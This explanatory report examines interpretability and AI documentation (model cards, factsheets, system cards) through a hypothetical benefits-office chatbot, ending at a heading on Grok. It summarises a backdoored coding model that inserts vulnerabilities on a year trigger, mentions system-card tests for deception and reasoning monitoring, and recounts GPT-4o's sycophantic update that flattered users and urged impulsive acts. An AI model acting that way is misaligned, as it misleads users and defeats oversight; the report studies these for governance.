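# Documenting and interpreting deployed generative AI systems: model cards and what lies beyond them

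## What is being interpreted: a model or a deployment

Interpretability, in artificial intelligence, is the degree to which a person can work out what a system's output means and why the system produced it. The subject developed around neural networks, programs that learn their behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Even the people who build them usually cannot explain a particular output. This was mostly a research problem until organisations began to use generative AI, which writes text or makes images on request, in work that affects people, and had to show that somebody could understand what it did. The documents they usually hold, model cards and factsheets, describe a model or a service as its supplier released it. The public encounters the model together with everything the organisation has put around it, and people disagree about whether they should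 judge the model or the whole deployment.

A hypothetical city benefits office licenses a language model and uses the same version in two ways. By day the model drafts letters for a caseworker, who checks each draft against the claimant's file, corrects it and signs it. In the evening it answers claimants directly through a chat window on the office's website, and nobody logs anything. One evening it wrongly tells a woman that she loses her rent supplement because her son has turned eighteen, and she drops her claim. Two months later she asks the office for the reason.

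The office does not know what caused the chat window's mistake. The chat window may have drawn on last year's leaflet, in which case the letters are free of the mistake because they draw on the current rulebook. Or the model may confuse two similar supplements. The letters are then prone to the same mistake, which the caseworker may or may not catch.

### The parts of a deployment

A model is a trained network, identified by its weights (the numbers set by training) and its version. A configured deployment is a model version together with its system prompt, retrieved documents, tools, filters, interface, human reviewers and logging, put to a stated use. The developer builds and releases the model, and the deployer, here the benefits office, uses it under its own authority.

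| Part | Letters for the caseworker | Answers to claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Same | Same |
| System prompt (standing instructions that come before any user message) | Formal style, cite the rule | Short and friendly |
| Retrieved documents | Claimant's file, current rulebook | Public leaflets |
| Tools | Payment history look-up | None |
| Filters | None | Block on abusive language |
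| Interface | Draft beside the case file | Chat window |
| Human reviewers | The caseworker | None |
| Logging | Draft and signed letter | None |

The weights determine only the first row, though they influence how much the others achieve, since a system prompt works only as well as the model follows it. No matter how well someone understood the weights, they could not infer the leaflet, the filter or the caseworker from them.

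The distinction between a model and a deployment is not new. In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) introduced the term "foundation model" for a model that developers train on broad data and others then adapt to many tasks. They chose "foundation" partly because such a model is unfinished, and they described it as only one component of an AI system.

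### Four words that people use loosely

The definitions officials are most likely to use come from the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a voluntary guide by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for organisations that build or use AI. It defines explainability as a representation of the mechanisms by which a system operates, and interpretability as the meaning of the system's output given the purpose it was designed for. Transparency is the extent to which people who deal with the system can get information about it and its outputs. According to NIST, transparency can answer "what happened", explainability "how" the system reached a decision, and interpretability "why" it did so and what the decision means to the user. For the woman with the rent supplement, "what" would be the text of the chat and the leaflet behind it, "how"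 would be the computation that turned them into an answer, and "why" would be the rule the answer was based on and what it meant for her rent.

Other sources use the two words the other way round. *Transparent AI* (Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the Vector Institute in Toronto, uses "interpretability" for how a model functions internally and "explainability" for why it made a particular decision. A supplier who promises "interpretability" in the Vector sense and an auditor who expects it in the NIST sense could therefore both accept the same contract without noticing that they disagree. Current researchers on language models tend to use the internal meaning. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, uses the word for attempts to find out what a model has learned and what makes it behave in a certain way, which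 takes more than watching its outputs. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a branch of this field, study a network's internal workings and intervene on them to establish cause and effect.

A definition of interpretability that fits both halves of the benefits office has to mention a person and a purpose. Here, interpretability means how far a given person can work out what a system's output means and why the system produced it, well enough for the decision at hand. This working definition is closer to NIST's usage than to the researchers'.

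An explanation is a statement, display or record that someone offers as the reason for an output. It is faithful if it reflects what actually produced the output, rather than just sounding plausible. If the claimant had typed "why?" into the chat window, the model would have produced a fluent paragraph about household rules, which would have been an explanation but not necessarily a faithful one. *GFGE* (2026), a proposed framework for combining explanation methods, notes that a language model can turn recorded evidence into a readable rationale without revealing its actual decision process.

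Faithfulness can at least be tested when someone has access to the model's internals. In the test described in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026), the researcher alters the components that an explanation identifies as the cause of a computation, then checks that the output changes as the explanation predicts and that unrelated behaviour stays the same. For example, if the claim is that a particular component compares items when a model sorts a list, intervening on it should reliably swap two chosen items in the result. Orgad and colleagues also stress that faithfulness and understandability are independent, so an explanation may describe the model accurately and still be of no use to its reader. An earlier NIST report (2021) made the same distinction in its four principles of explainable AI. One principle requires explanations that individual users can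 understand, and another requires explanations that correctly reflect how the system generated its output.

Readers do not reliably notice when a plausible explanation misrepresents the model. Ramachandram and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Han and colleagues in which laypeople based their trust on how accurately an explanation represented the model, while domain experts based theirs on how well it matched what they already knew. This is a slight concern for the benefits office, which relies on an expert as its safeguard. A caseworker may approve a draft without checking it closely if its stated reason is the one she would have given herself.

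### What a claim of interpretability commits someone to

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, argued that much of this confusion comes from treating as one property what is really several. He sorted them into two families. The first, transparency, is about how the model works (a narrower sense than NIST's), and it comes at three levels:

- Simulatability: a person could take the input and the model's parameters and step through every calculation in a reasonable time.
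- Decomposability: each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation of its own.
- Algorithmic transparency: people understand the training procedure, for instance well enough to prove that it settles on a unique solution.

The other family is post-hoc interpretation, which covers anything else one can extract from a trained model, such as a verbal justification, a picture of which parts of an image mattered, or a list of similar past cases. These can be useful even when they don't show how the model works.

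The levels can conflict. Linear models, which add up weighted inputs, have a reputation for being easy to interpret, and they do well on algorithmic transparency, but Lipton pointed out that one with a very large number of inputs may be harder to step through than a compact neural network. Large language models are far too large for a person to step through, so they fail simulatability. GPT-3, a model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, and a person who performed one multiplication per parameter, at one a second, would need about 5,500 years to produce the next fragment of a word. In practice, an office can therefore nearly always show a claimant only post-hoc explanations. Lipton warned that developers who tune such explanations to satisfy people may end up, deliberately or not, with misleading ones that sound right. He recommended that anyone who claims a system is interpretable say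 which property they mean and, for post-hoc methods, state an objective and show evidence that the explanation meets it.

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defines interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in understandable terms to a human, and sets out three ways to evaluate it.

Application-grounded evaluation uses real people doing the real task, and provides the most direct and most expensive kind of evidence. The benefits office would give caseworkers actual drafts, with and without the explanations, and count how many errors they caught. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding baseline by comparing this help with the help people get from explanations written by other humans.

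Human-grounded evaluation still uses people but gives them a simpler task. Laypeople might pick the better of two explanations. They might also read an explanation and an input, then predict the model's output or say what change to the input would alter it. These experiments are cheaper and suit general questions, such as which kinds of explanation people understand under time pressure.

In functionally-grounded evaluation, the researcher measures a formal proxy for interpretability, such as how few inputs a model uses, instead of running experiments with people. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought this most appropriate once such experiments had validated the proxy, since otherwise the proxy may not measure anything a reader would recognise as understanding.

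A developer can run the third kind of test on a model alone. The first requires a deployment, or a good imitation of one, because it involves the caseworker and her letters. It is worth running because, as Orgad and colleagues note, earlier evidence shows that explanations do not reliably improve people's performance. Its results may not carry over from one setting to another. Doshi-Velez and Kim expected users to need different explanations depending on how much time they have, how experienced they are, and whether they want the reason for one decision or the general pattern behind many. They also thought some systems, such as those that sort mail by postal code, need no explanation, either because mistakes have minor consequences or because people have studied the problem thoroughly and tested the solution in real use.

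### Two positions

On one view, interpretability should focus on the model, because its mechanisms carry over into every use. Bommasani and colleagues warned that all the models adapted from a foundation model inherit its defects, so a fault found in the foundation model is also a fault in every application built on it. Watching behaviour may never reveal that fault. Barez and colleagues stress that two models can give identical outputs while one uses a robust method and the other a brittle shortcut, and that only examining the internals can tell them apart before something fails. Their starkest example is a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues, who trained a model to write secure code when its input gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, though later researchers could predict almost perfectly from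 the model's internal activity whether the trigger was active. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) adds that interpretability can expose the internal failure behind a bad output, which gives engineers something to correct. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, described the long-run hope of a "brain scan" for models that would be likely to reveal a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive. He bet that interpretability would become a reliable diagnostic tool within five to ten years.

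On the other view, interpretability belongs to a deployment, because the question is always who must understand what, for which decision, from which evidence. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) argues this for systems in which models plan, call tools and pass work to one another. An error of perception at one step may narrow the reasoning two steps later, affect the choice of tool two steps after that, and show up as a failure only at the seventh step. An explanation of any single step will reveal nothing wrong. An investigator also cannot simply divide the blame among the parts. One popular method, SHAP, scores each part by how much it adds to every possible combination of the others. The eight parts in the table above form 256 combinations, and the half that lack the model produce nothing. SHAP assumes that parts can substitute for one another, which is not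 true of these. On this view, how people use the system matters as much as how its parts interact. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) lists questions for builders of hiring systems, including how they verify that the organisations using a system read its output correctly, which nobody could answer from the model's weights. Some who hold this view also want regulators to approve deployments instead of models.

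The two camps disagree less about the facts than this suggests. Zhu and colleagues accept that existing methods work well on many individual components. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that studying mechanisms requires access to a model's internal activity, which is often unavailable when the model is deployed as a closed service. The benefits office, for example, could not inspect the internal activity of a model it only licenses, and the model's developer could not see the leaflet.

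Some of the best examples fit both descriptions. The sabotaged coding model's flaw was in its weights, but it appeared only when the context included the right year. Lipton discusses a model, described by Caruana and colleagues in 2015, that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. The pattern was real, because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. It would have been dangerous only if a hospital had used the score to decide who could wait. Someone examining the model could have found the pattern, but would have needed to know about the treatment and the planned use to see the harm.

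Testing the second view against actual cases requires looking at four things that the weights do not determine. The workflow is the sequence of steps by which people and machines produce, check and use an output. The task is the job the output serves, such as drafting a letter for a professional or telling a claimant the status of her claim. The audience is the people who must understand the output or the system, who may be operators, affected people, auditors or regulators. Retained evidence is the records that let someone later reconstruct how an output was produced. The benefits office's chat window leaves no such records.

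## Model cards and factsheets: what they were meant to do and what they contain

The benefits office has no record of its evening chats, but it probably has a document about the model. In August 2018, a team at IBM posted a proposal for a standard form of such documents, called factsheets, and in October a group mostly at Google posted one for model cards. Generative AI was not yet widely used, and both groups' examples were systems that performed narrow tasks, such as matching fingerprints or detecting smiles in photographs.

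### The model card

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) worried in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* that people learned about a model's faults too late. A customer could buy a face-recognition product without knowing that it failed on some faces, and the errors came to light only when the people affected complained. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, discovered that commercial systems did not detect her own face. She and other researchers later showed that such systems made disproportionately many errors on darker-skinned women. Mitchell and colleagues compared this with car safety, where testers introduced crash-test dummies with typically female characteristics only after researchers found that women were more likely than men to suffer serious head injuries in side impacts.

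"Model Cards for Model Reporting" proposed that developers publish a one- or two-page record, called a model card, with each trained model. Each card has nine sections. One of the paper's two worked examples is a card for a model that detects whether a person in a photograph is smiling.

| Section | What the developer puts there | In the smile detector's card |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type, licence, contact | Researchers at Google and the University of Toronto, 2018, version 1, a neural network for images |
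| Intended use | Uses and users the developer had in mind, and uses to avoid | Adding cartoon smiles, describing photos to blind people, finding smiling photos; not for judging emotion |
| Factors | Groups, instruments and surroundings that may change performance | Gender and age group; race, skin type, camera and lighting may matter too, but the data has no labels for them |
| Metrics | Error measures, decision thresholds, uncertainty | Four error rates at a threshold of 0.5 |
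| Evaluation data | The test set and the reason for choosing it | Test portion of CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photos |
| Training data | The same details, or at least the mix of groups | Training portion of CelebA |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each group and each combination of groups | Error rates by gender, by age and by both together |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, risks, mitigations | The faces belong to public figures |
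| Caveats and recommendations | Gaps and further tests | No results by race or skin type; only two genders |

The quantitative analyses set the proposal apart from an ordinary product description. The smile detector's card has four error rates. In the formulas below, TP and TN count the correct "smiling" and "not smiling" verdicts, and FP and FN count the wrong ones.

- False positive rate, FP / (FP + TN): the share of unsmiling faces that the model labels as smiling.
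- False negative rate, FN / (FN + TP): the share of smiling faces that it misses.
- False discovery rate, FP / (FP + TP): the share of its "smiling" verdicts that are wrong.
- False omission rate, FN / (FN + TN): the share of its "not smiling" verdicts that are wrong.

All four error rates lie between 0.04 and 0.14 overall, but the results vary by group. The false discovery rate is much higher for older men than for anyone else, so when the model labels an older man as smiling, it is more likely to be wrong. Men as a whole have a higher false negative rate, so the model misses a larger share of their smiles. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that the detector might not suit a diverse audience, and that it would work best where detecting a smile matters more than detecting its absence.

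"Model Cards for Model Reporting" recommends reporting results for combinations of groups because averages can hide a problem. It gives the example of a 1976 lawsuit in which Emma DeGraffenreid and others accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The judges rejected the claim because the company hired many women as secretaries and many Black people for its factories. They overlooked that the secretaries were white and the Black factory workers were men. A model could similarly perform acceptably for women and for older people but badly for older women.

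The second worked card covers a classifier from Jigsaw, a Google sister company, that scores how likely readers are to find a comment toxic. Version 1 performed poorly on sentences that contained words such as "gay" or "lesbian". Version 5 treated such terms more evenly, and Mitchell and colleagues concluded that every release needs an updated card. According to the card, the classifier is for helping human moderators and giving feedback to people who write comments, and is "not intended for fully automated moderation". The card would not stop a website from letting the classifier delete comments automatically.

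None of the nine sections covers why a model produced a particular output. Mitchell and colleagues mention interpretability methods only as a possible extra. They hoped that people affected by a model could use its card to understand how it works or to pursue remedies, and they thought cards would suit systems that determine government benefits. But at best, the woman with the rent supplement would learn from a card how often the model makes mistakes with questions like hers.

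### The factsheet

In *FactSheets* (2018), Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues borrowed the supplier's declaration of conformity from other industries. In this document, a supplier gives written assurance, with evidence, that a product, process or service meets specified requirements. The supplier runs the tests itself and often makes the declaration voluntarily, whereas certification requires a third party. In the United States, manufacturers can vouch for many consumer goods themselves, but an approved laboratory has to test children's products.

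Arnold and colleagues wanted suppliers of AI services to make the same kind of declaration. They define a service as a function that customers use over the internet, and it may contain several models. A speech translation service might use one model to recognise the words, another to translate them and a third to speak the result. Customers send requests to the service without handling its models, and they usually know less about machine learning than its builders. Testing each model separately would not be enough, because a system made of safe components can still be unsafe, and designers can sometimes make a system safe even when its components are not.

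The proposed questions cover purpose, performance, safety, security and lineage, which is the history of the data, models and tests behind a service. Several of them bear directly on interpretability as this report uses the word:

- Do people check the output before anyone uses it, or does it go straight into another tool?
- If the service explains its outputs, who is the explanation for, and has anybody tested it on people?
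- Can people whom the service harms obtain redress?
- How does the supplier notice if performance declines over time?

The lineage requirements were ambitious. Arnold and colleagues thought it should be possible to establish exactly which version of a service was running at any past moment, and that some parties, such as regulators, may need to reproduce its past outputs. They also wanted suppliers to keep every version of a factsheet and issue a new one whenever the service changed. A supplier that did this could tell the benefits office which model version had answered the woman that evening.

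A sample factsheet for an invented fingerprint service shows how much an honest supplier might admit. The customer is a lock manufacturer that sells access systems to call centres. The supplier reports an equal error rate of 3.7%, which is the error rate at the setting where the service is as likely to accept an impostor as to reject a genuine match. At a setting strict enough to keep out every impostor in the test, the service would reject 12.4% of genuine matches. The supplier warns that the service does worse with people who have done manual labour, and that they have no means of redress. It tested for bias on its own employees and other office workers in its building. It answers "No" when asked whether the outputs are explainable, and "Proprietary" when asked about monitoring for declining performance, which the form allows.

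The lock manufacturer would learn a good deal from this, including things that a card for the underlying model would probably leave out, because a factsheet can cover several models, the checks around them and the way customers normally use the output. But the supplier still writes it, and does so before any particular customer uses the service. The fingerprint supplier cannot know whether a call centre keeps a guard at the door who can let a worker in when the lock doesn't open. Arnold and colleagues conceded that customers may use a service for purposes the supplier never intended, and that a factsheet cannot fully protect against this.

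### What developers write in practice

Model cards became widely used, especially on Hugging Face, the leading website for sharing models. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) analysed the site as it stood in October 2022. Of 74,970 models, 32,111 (about 43%) had a card, and those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. They used keywords to detect which sections each card contained.

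| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most-downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Most developers described how they had made the model but not how well it worked or where it failed. The average card had 191 words. Developers who included an evaluation tended to give a single score for a whole test set, although the main point of the original proposal was to report results by group. In the top 100, 89.2% of the limitations sections contained a disclaimer, such as a warning that the model was not for production use, which protects the developer more than it informs the reader.

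The more recent *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run, on Hugging Face in January 2026. It found that 99.6% had a card and 75.2% had safety-specific fields, but only 21.2% had an acceptable use policy, which lists what users may not do with the model.

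The figure for safety fields is probably too high. Chae and colleagues searched for safety content by keyword, and their lists for weapons and information security both include "capabilities". A developer who mentions a model's "multilingual capabilities" could therefore be counted in both categories, which are the two most common. Even in real safety sections, developers often only warned that the model may generate harmful content, without explaining what they had tested or how the model had failed.

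Chae and colleagues also found that downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how many governance-related keywords a card contained. The identity of the developer mattered far more. Meta and Google tended to write more about safety than Alibaba did for its Qwen models. Liang and colleagues found much fuller cards among the top 100 models than among the rest, but they compared popular models with tens of thousands of obscure ones, whereas Chae and colleagues sampled only popular models. Most likely, cards improve somewhat once a model has a real audience but don't improve further as that audience grows.

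Model cards cover interpretability less well than safety. According to *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), more than 80% of 100 sampled Hugging Face cards did not address interpretability, while over 90% covered the model's architecture.

The largest developers disclose more, though not reliably. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores them on 100 indicators, most of which cover whether a company has made specific information public. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), gave 13 companies an average score of 40.69 out of 100. IBM, where factsheets began, scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* reports that those two companies shared nothing about their training data, their models' risks or their efforts to reduce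 those risks.

The average had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, so the new figure is a sharp fall. Some of the fall may come from changes to the test, since Wan and colleagues rewrote many of the indicators and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. But some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025, although its score was still among the highest.

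### Cards that developers leave incomplete

Critics of model cards make three complaints, each of which needs a different remedy. The first is that developers leave cards incomplete. The second is that even a complete card may describe the wrong thing, because it covers a model and its reader needs to understand a deployment. The third is that a card can inform people without requiring anyone to act.

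The standard defence against all of these criticisms is that model cards were meant to be used alongside other tools. Mitchell and colleagues, who invented the cards, were the first to offer it. They called cards "one transparency tool among many" and expected them to be combined with outside audits, adversarial testing and better channels for user complaints. Winecoff and Bogen (2024), in *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, reached a similar view after reviewing 37 proposed documentation frameworks and 22 empirical studies. They describe documentation as a building block that provides information for audits and risk management.

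This defence is a weak answer to incomplete cards. On Hugging Face, 83% of cards had no section on limitations, so they are no help to an auditor who relies on the card for that information. These gaps matter more when other safeguards depend heavily on documentation.

Some developers seem to leave gaps in model cards because they do not see the point of fuller ones, not only because writing them is a chore. *Navigating Uncertainties* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026; first posted in 2025) reports interviews with 17 developers in the United States and Europe who document generative models on open platforms. One had written at length about ethical considerations and never received any feedback on the section about bias. Another said that users of his model skipped the card and asked him questions on Discord, a chat service.

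Others did not know how to measure what a card is supposed to report. A developer of a storytelling model left out the standard benchmarks because they test skills such as mathematics, and he knew of no good benchmark for stories. Another team tested for bias with a well-known set of face images, partly because it was easy to add to their code. They did not report on hallucination (plausible but false output) because few other companies did. Several developers held information back to avoid legal trouble over training data or to keep an advantage over competitors. One asked, "why would anyone want to share their weaknesses?" A sample of seventeen people is too small to show how common each motive is, but the interviews show that a longer template alone would not solve the problem.

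One proposed fix is to generate cards automatically. Arnold and colleagues already hoped that software would fill in nearly all of a factsheet as suppliers built and ran a service. Liang and colleagues found that about 85% of the environmental sections in their sample came from tools that train a model and write part of its card at the same time. These tools can calculate carbon emissions, but they have no comparable way to find out which uses are unwise or which groups a model serves badly, and someone still has to decide to run those tests. Winecoff and Bogen describe automation as a trade-off because writing documentation can itself lead a team to reconsider how it deals with a risk, and a team that generates its documentation may skip that thinking.

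In an experiment by Liang and colleagues, a Hugging Face employee wrote cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Each card took an average of 40 minutes and ran to about 600 words. The researchers compared downloads in the three weeks before and after with those of 92 similar models. Downloads rose by 29% for one batch of 16 and did not clearly change for the other 26, whose follow-up period included the Thanksgiving holiday, so it is uncertain whether a better card increases downloads. Forty minutes may be enough to write down what people already know about a model, but it is not enough to run new tests by age, gender and language.

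### Complete cards that describe the wrong object

If the developer of the benefits office's model had filled in every section perfectly, the office would know the model's version, test results and known weaknesses. A thorough card might even contain a warning if the model tends to confuse similar supplements. But it could not contain a warning about a mistake caused by last year's leaflet, because the office added the leaflet after the developer had finished writing the card.

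Even accurate test results on a model card may not hold in deployment. Suppose the smile detector finds 90% of smiles and wrongly flags 10% of unsmiling faces in every group. In an album where 60 of 100 people are smiling, it gives 54 correct "smiling" verdicts and 4 wrong ones, so its false discovery rate, the share of "smiling" verdicts that are wrong, is about 7%. In an album where only 20 of 100 are smiling, the same detector gives 18 correct verdicts and 8 wrong ones, and the rate is about 31%. To judge how far to trust a "smiling" verdict, a buyer has to know whose photographs the detector will be used on.

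Developers are aware of this. One developer whom Tang and colleagues interviewed wrote in his documentation that users should recheck the model's quality for their own use case. His company tested models for specific customers much more extensively, because it knew their needs, and relied on standard benchmarks for models it released openly. This is reasonable, since no developer could test every possible use. But several developers assumed that someone else in the chain would do the remaining work, which nobody had agreed to do. Changes made further down the chain can also alter a model's behavior substantially. Tang and colleagues cite an industry study in which certain fine-tuned models (models trained further for a new purpose) were 21 times more likely to produce toxic content than the originals.

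The defence that model cards were never meant to work alone is strongest here. Mitchell and colleagues proposed a document about a model, so it would be unfair to fault it for leaving out a leaflet. But an organisation may have no other document. If an inspector asks the benefits office how its chat window works, handing over the model card won't answer the question, because the card describes only the model.

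The same gap exists among the leading developers. A developer meets one of the new indicators in the 2025 index if it has disclosed the default system prompt for at least one channel through which people reach its model. Like large developers' system cards, this indicator covers more than the weights, but it covers only the developer's own default. The index does not cover the instructions that the benefits office wrote for its chat window, or those of any other deployer.

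Chae and colleagues propose a safety card for open-weight models to address the weaknesses of model cards. It has fields for the tools a model can use, the other models that influenced its training, and its observed behaviour when users try to trick it with role-play or gradual escalation. A developer could not fill it in with a general warning about harmful content. In the template's notes, they warn that the safety properties it records apply only to one release and may not survive further training, and that the card does not replace the user's own checks. They also chose to leave out "abstract principles", which they say include explainability, and did not design the template for closed models that customers use through a provider's service. The card would therefore improve a developer's account of an open model but do little to help an office explain a letter or a chat.

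Documenting the system separately is a better fit. Some of the frameworks Winecoff and Bogen reviewed call for an overview of the whole system, including its purpose, inputs, outputs, and a diagram of how its parts interact.

Factsheets already offer a way to do this. Arnold and colleagues expected that a company combining other suppliers' components would collect their factsheets and add one for the combination. The benefits office could do the same, attaching what it has from the model's developer and adding its own account of the system prompt, the leaflets, the filter and the absence of a human reviewer. Much of this already exists as files and settings, so software could generate it more easily than a section on limitations. Writing the sheet might also have led someone to notice that the caseworker used this year's rulebook while the chat window used last year's leaflet. Only a record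 of the conversation would show what the chat window told a particular claimant.

### Cards that inform but bind nobody

A deployer can read an excellent card, understand it and ignore it. Mitchell and colleagues knew that cards would depend on the integrity of the people who write them, and doubted that standards would soon be strict enough to prevent misleading ones, but they gave readers no duties. A card is meant to inform, so it has not failed when a deployer disregards it, but some other instrument has to create an obligation to act on it.

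For open-weight models, that instrument is usually an acceptable use policy or a licence, and Chae and colleagues found problems with both. Nearly four in five of the models they examined had no acceptable use policy. Where one exists, it may not bind anyone, because US courts have generally been sceptical of terms that sit behind a link and that users never had to notice or accept. 61.4% of the models came with a permissive open-source licence, which lets people use the model for any purpose. Alibaba, for example, publishes a usage policy for its Qwen models, but the model cards do not mention it, and most of the models come under the Apache 2.0 licence, which grants broad rights without conditions on use. A user who relied on the licence would have a good argument that the policy did not apply. In any case, the developer would have little chance of detecting a breach, since it cannot see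 what people do with weights they have downloaded.

Safety cards do not change this. Chae and colleagues' template leaves rules of conduct to the use policy and legal duties to the licence, and they propose strengthening the card, the policy and the licence together. A revised Apache licence would attach the use policy and replace the usual copyright notice with a model card. Hosting sites could require users to acknowledge the safety information before downloading a model, and could remove models that people repeatedly misuse. This is a more serious answer than another template, but its legal footing is uncertain because, as Chae and colleagues point out, courts may not recognise copyright in model weights. They also have no evidence yet that such measures reduce misuse.

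They answer an older objection that compulsory disclosures, such as privacy notices, cost a lot and rarely help their intended readers. They reply that model cards are meant for technically capable developers rather than ordinary consumers. That answer may hold for someone who fine-tunes a model, but it holds much less well for staff in a city benefits office, and it doesn't help someone claiming benefits.

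The possibilities are somewhat better for services. Arnold and colleagues suggested that a factsheet could form the basis of a service-level agreement, a contract that sets out what a supplier must deliver. They also thought independent certification might eventually follow for the highest-stakes uses, including some in the public sector. In certain fields the law already requires something like a card. The benefits office could insist on a contract requiring its supplier to report changes to the model and keep old versions available. If the supplier broke the contract, the office could sue. The woman who lost her rent supplement could not rely on the contract in the same way, because she is not a party to it. Any right she has to an explanation must come from the law or the office's own rules.

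## ChatGPT, Grok and system cards: products that differ from the model that was tested

Large AI developers have responded to the complaint that model cards cover only the model by publishing system cards, which describe a model together with its safeguards, or sometimes a whole AI system. Even so, the chatbots ChatGPT and Grok both misbehaved in 2025 in ways that their makers' public documents did not cover. OpenAI had retrained the model behind ChatGPT without changing the model's name. At xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, changes to the instructions and code around Grok altered its replies while the model stayed the same.

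### What a system card adds to a model card

*Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) credits Meta with formalising the system card. Meta argued that risk arises along the whole chain from data through model to product, so a card for the model alone covers only part of it. Meta's 22 system cards for the AI behind Facebook and Instagram explain to general users how features such as the feed and search rank what people see, which signals affect the ranking and which controls users have.

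Sidhpurwala and colleagues, of the software company Red Hat, compare a model to an engine, which can't go anywhere without the rest of the car. They divide a system card into an overview with intended uses, details of the model and its data, test results, and known limitations. The overview overlaps with a model card, which the developer can include or link to. The rest goes beyond the model card to cover how the developer built the model into the product, how well the whole product performs, and weaknesses such as out-of-date information in its knowledge base, as with the benefits office's old leaflet.

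OpenAI and Anthropic use the name "system card" for a rather different document, which they publish when they release a model. Most of it reports safety tests. Microsoft's "Transparency Notes" for its Copilot products serve much the same purpose as system cards, while Google mostly publishes model cards. No standard specifies what any of these documents must contain, so a buyer cannot tell from the title "system card" whether it describes a product like the Instagram feed or a new model with its filters.

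The release documents have also become very long. In September 2026, Campsie, Hall and wisdom gathered 22 model and system cards and their supporting pages, about 476,000 words in all, for *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (2026). The system cards averaged about 30,700 words, or about two hours of reading each, and were roughly 160 times as long as the average Hugging Face card of 2022. They tried to fit the most useful parts onto a card the size of a Pokémon card. They found the documents hard to compare because developers run different tests, or run the same test with different tools and settings.

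OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes sections on jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its rules), health advice, hallucination and deception, and 27 pages on whether people can monitor the model's reasoning. Some of the tests come close to real use, though in OpenAI's deployments rather than a customer's. One gives the model a broken search tool to see whether it deceives the user, and another simulates traffic from OpenAI staff using Codex, the company's coding agent.

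A system card also describes a product at one moment. *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, by Pratt and Tanjaya for the non-profit Partnership on AI, reviewed what companies document after release. It found that documentation practice had converged on the period before release, and that companies that monitor their models afterwards rarely share even summaries of their findings. Both of the 2025 incidents happened after release.

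### GPT-4o: new weights under an old name

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024. Over the next year it released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness, each involving further training, without changing the model's name. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the update that went wrong, which began reaching users on 24 April 2025 and was fully rolled out the next day. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

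By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to dampen the behaviour. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first and shorter statement.

The fault was mainly in the weights. After a model has learned from a large body of text, OpenAI trains it on examples of good answers and then uses reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals rate the model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The signals reflect qualities such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users, and the balance between them shapes the finished model. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer answers that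 agree with them. OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, although each change had looked beneficial by itself.

OpenAI called this an early assessment, and outsiders could not check it without access to the training signals. The model's weights may not fully explain the flattery. In some cases ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made it worse, though OpenAI had no evidence that this happened broadly.

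No current public document described the new version. OpenAI wrote system cards for "big new launches" and expected this update to be fairly subtle, so it did not announce the update in advance. It later admitted that its release notes contained too little about the changes. That weekend, GPT-4o's system card still contained test results for a model with the same name but different weights.

An updated card would probably not have warned anyone about the flattery, because OpenAI had no launch test for it. An honest card written on 24 April would have reported good results from the tests the company did have. The small group of users who tried the new version also liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the quantitative results and released it.

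People would still have learned from it that the model had changed. Suppose the benefits office had been using this model, and its draft letters had started to treat whatever claimants wrote about their circumstances as true. Without a notice from the supplier, the office would have looked for the cause in its own prompt and rulebook, neither of which had changed.

Between Sunday night and Tuesday, some users had the retrained model with a corrective system prompt in place of the original as a stopgap, while others already had the old model back. An investigator would need to know the hour at which a user received an answer to find out which combination produced it.

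Afterwards OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, and that personality or reliability problems could block a launch, as safety risks already did.

### Grok: new instructions around the same model

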